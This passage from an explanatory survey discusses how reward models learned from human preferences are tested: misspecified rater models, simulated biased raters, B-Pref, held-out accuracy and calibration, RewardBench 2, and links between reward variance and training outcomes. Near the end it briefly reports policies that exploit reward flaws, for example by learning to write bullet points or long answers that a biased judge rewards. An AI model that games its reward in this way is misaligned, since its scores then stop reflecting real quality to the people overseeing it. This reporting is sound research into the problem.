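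This argument also works for Bradley-Terry comparisons if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the pairs differ in every feature and the reward gaps are bounded. It doesn't work for the weights of a neural network. Even where it holds, it offers less protection than it seems to, because the error can stay within the limit while the fitted reward ranks two answers the wrong way round. This happens in the earlier example, where the shorter answer is better by 0.5 but raters pick the longer one 57% of the time. Bradley-Terry with the true reward would predict 38%, which is a divergence of 0.079. For gaps in this range c is about 0.235, so the squared error is at most 0.67. The fitted gap is wrong by 0.8, which gives a squared error of 0.64.

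The limit applies to the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires reducing the divergence to a quarter. The limit also loosens as raters become more certain. At a reward gap of 5, c is about 0.0066 and the multiplier 2/c is about 300. A developer can't calculate the divergence, because it depends on the true reward.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship between the divergence and the error in the reward on small grids and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. On the grids, the learner had to infer the value of a distant goal from simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, it had to infer the position of the pad from players who misjudged the thrusters or hadn't finished learning. In all these tests, the error in the reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence.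 The theory alone guarantees little here, because for false beliefs about slipping on these grids, its upper bound on the divergence is 75,000 times the error in the believed probabilities.

They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. These people tended to neglect gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner modelled the player as a mixture of near-optimal play and this human policy, and the inferred position became steadily more accurate as the human share rose. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because the learner had only one number to infer and each increase in the human share moved its model directly closer to the true one. A real improvement to a model might fix one fault and introduce another.

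### Simulated people with known biases

Larger errors can make reward learning much less accurate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who plan by the standard method for finding the best actions, but with one step altered. Some overestimated their control over random events, some were too optimistic, some feared losses more than they valued gains, and others were short-sighted in various ways. The learner started with 64 equally likely reward functions and updated on up to 30 steps of behaviour. Its score was the negative logarithm of the probability it finally gave the true reward function, so lower is better. A learner that ignores the person's behaviour scores ln 64, or 4.16.

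When the learner knew the person's bias, every type of bias except loss aversion had some setting at which the learner learned more than it did from perfectly rational behaviour. A driving simulation shows why. With four possible reward functions, a learner with no information scores 1.386, and lower is better. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much she valued speed, so the learner still scored 1.383. The score fell to 0.690 with a driver who planned only three steps ahead, because she overtook by leaving the road if she valued speed enough.

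The learner did far worse when it assumed that everyone was noisily rational with β = 10. This assumption mattered much more than which bias the person had. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the person, because it became confident in a wrong answer. If it gives the truth a probability of 0.1%, for example, its log loss is 6.9. On one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The learner concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

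A roughly correct model was often good enough. Assuming the right bias with the wrong strength usually beat assuming noisy rationality, and so did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another. Part of the harm may come from fixing the rationality coefficient β at 10, since fitting it to the data partly helps.

Most of these biases affect planning, and a rater who compares two finished clips has nothing to plan. They would matter if she judged decisions, because she would have to imagine what happens next. But loss aversion and a focus on the most intense moment could distort comparisons directly. Chan and colleagues didn't test comparisons, so the size of that harm is unknown.

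### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

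In the worst case, a wrong model of the rater makes the learner update towards the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person dislikes lava but knows only two routes, which cross three and four squares of it. She takes the first. The learner's model wrongly gives her routes that cross zero, one or three squares, so she seems to have chosen the one with the most lava. Under the Luce-Shepard rule with β = 1, this choice has a probability of 3.5% if each square is worth −1 and 84% if each is worth +1. The choice therefore favours the conclusion that she likes lava by 24 to 1. With the correct options, it would favour the conclusion that she dislikes lava by 2.7 to 1.

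Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of mistake on four grids, with 24 cases of each kind. Regret here is the true reward lost by acting on the mistaken inference instead of the correct one.

| What the learner gets wrong | Best option available to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
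| Does both | Yes | 0.00 |
| Adds options she didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so the high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. The researchers suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the mistake in the last row less likely.

This problem mostly disappears in pairwise comparisons because, as Freedman and colleagues point out, the options are the two behaviours on the screen. It could return when raters rank many answers. If a rater reads four of nine answers carefully and puts the rest in any order, it is wrong to assume, as a Plackett-Luce model does, that she chose from all nine.

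### Planting a known reward

Nobody knows the true reward of a real rater, so researchers also test methods on simulated raters who follow a known reward function, as Christiano and colleagues did. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, turned this into a standard test with two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One simulated rater always picks the better clip, and each of the others has one fault or habit:

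- She chooses by Bradley-Terry with β = 1.
- She gives the opposite answer 10% of the time.
- She declines to answer if neither clip contains much reward.
- She calls close pairs equal.
- She gives more weight to later steps, so that the first step of a 50-step clip counts for only 0.6% as much as the last.

The score is the true reward the trained agent earns, divided by what an agent earns when it trains on the true reward directly. For the robot arms, it is the success rate. Lee and colleagues tested an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' procedure and a newer method, PEBBLE, which starts with a period of free exploration. Both did fairly well with the raters who never gave a wrong answer. On the four-legged walking task, raters who skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than one who always picked the better clip. But both methods often did badly with the first two raters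 on the list, and label smoothing hardly helped against flipped answers.

The first rater on the list chooses by the rule the learner assumes. Her poor results therefore show how much noisy answers hurt learning when comparisons are limited, even if the model of the rater is right. To measure the effect of a wrong model, a developer should compare equally noisy raters, only one of whom fits the model.

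Simulated raters have only the faults programmed into them. The standard raters in B-Pref have no preference for length, confidence or agreement, and each has only one fault. A developer can add such a bias, for instance a bonus of 0.8 for the longer answer, and check whether the planned safeguards detect it. This tests the safeguards against that bias but doesn't show whether real raters have it.

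### Predicting held-out choices

The easiest test on real data is to set some comparisons aside and see how well the reward model predicts them. This catches overfitting, and setting aside whole prompts or raters also shows whether the model works for new ones. The score should be compared with the highest score possible. If raters pick the more popular answer in each pair 75% of the time, no model can predict more than 75% of individual choices.

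The main weakness of testing on held-out choices is that they share the raters' bias, so the test can favor a reward model that has learned it. In the length example, a reward model that has learned the bias predicts 57% of new choices correctly, while the true reward function predicts 43%. The biased model's average loss is 0.68. The true reward function's is 0.76, which is worse than the 0.69 from assigning each option a probability of 50%. A developer who selects reward models by this test would reject the true reward function.

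Calibration is a stricter test of the same kind. The developer collects the pairs on which the model predicts, say, an 80% preference and checks whether raters agree about 80% of the time. Measuring that rate to within four percentage points takes nearly 400 comparisons. Checking calibration can detect reward gaps of the wrong size, which accuracy does not measure. But the biased model in the length example passes, because it predicts a 57% preference and raters choose that answer 57% of the time. A model that predicts 50% for every pair also passes if the order of the answers is random, so calibration is useful only alongside accuracy.

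Labels that don't depend on raters' preferences avoid the shared bias. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. This tests the sizes of reward gaps against facts, but it only works for questions that have factually correct answers.

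### Judging the behaviour that the reward produces

The most direct test is to use the reward model and look at the result. Developers would like to avoid this expense by relying on benchmarks, and recent evidence suggests that benchmarks are adequate for some uses but not others.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of their picks (0.87). Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The starting model averaged 54.1 on the final tests, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped because they came from a different family of language models than the one being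 trained. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model rather than use the model itself.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why the two uses differ. Picking the best of several answers depends only on their order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the rewards are. If the likely answers all get almost the same reward, the policy improves very slowly, even if their order is perfect. The researchers prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward over the initial policy's answers, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the bound tenfold.

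In their experiment, an existing reward model played the part of the true reward, and all rewards were on a common scale.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned from the dataset's answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
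| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward ranks every pair correctly, but the policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate rewards. Early in training, a learned reward worked better than the true one. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. These figures come from a few reward models, one of which the researchers built to make the point. Accuracy still matters in longer training, since the true reward levels off sooner under a learned reward and may then fall.

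Some errors in the reward model can even help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that a policy can get stuck for a long time on mediocre answers it already produces often. A reward model that scores those answers too low can speed up learning. Errors on answers the policy almost never writes make little difference at first. The researchers therefore weighted each ranking mistake by the harm it would do in training. This weighted measure usually predicted the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

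Two reward models can also be equally accurate for different reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model with each of two AI judges that write out their reasoning. The last two columns show how often a correct choice came with an explanation that missed the real reason.

| Benchmark | RRM-32B accuracy | Qwen3-14B accuracy | RRM-32B, wrong reason | Qwen3-14B, wrong reason |
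|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Reward rose steadily under both judges, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. If a judge prefers the right answer because of its bullet points, the policy learns to write bullet points. Two judges are too few to establish the cause, and another AI model both wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges against them. But the comparison shows that judges with nearly equal scores on three benchmarks can lead to opposite training outcomes.

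The outcome can also depend on when training stops. In an experiment from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a writing model trained with a judge that had been trained for the task peaked at 803 Elo points but fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a model trained with the untrained version of the judge had 542. Better benchmarks may narrow the gap between reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the models trained with them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, reports that its scores match that quality more closely than other benchmarks' scores do.

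Good behaviour in one setting doesn't prove that the reward function is right. An agent may do well because it never reached states where the reward is wrong during training, and Hong and colleagues note that a new environment can magnify small errors. Bad behaviour doesn't prove that the reward is wrong either, since the reinforcement learning may be at fault. The result also depends on who judges the behaviour. If the original raters favoured long answers, then they, or a model fitted to their choices, will give high marks to a system that has learned to write them.
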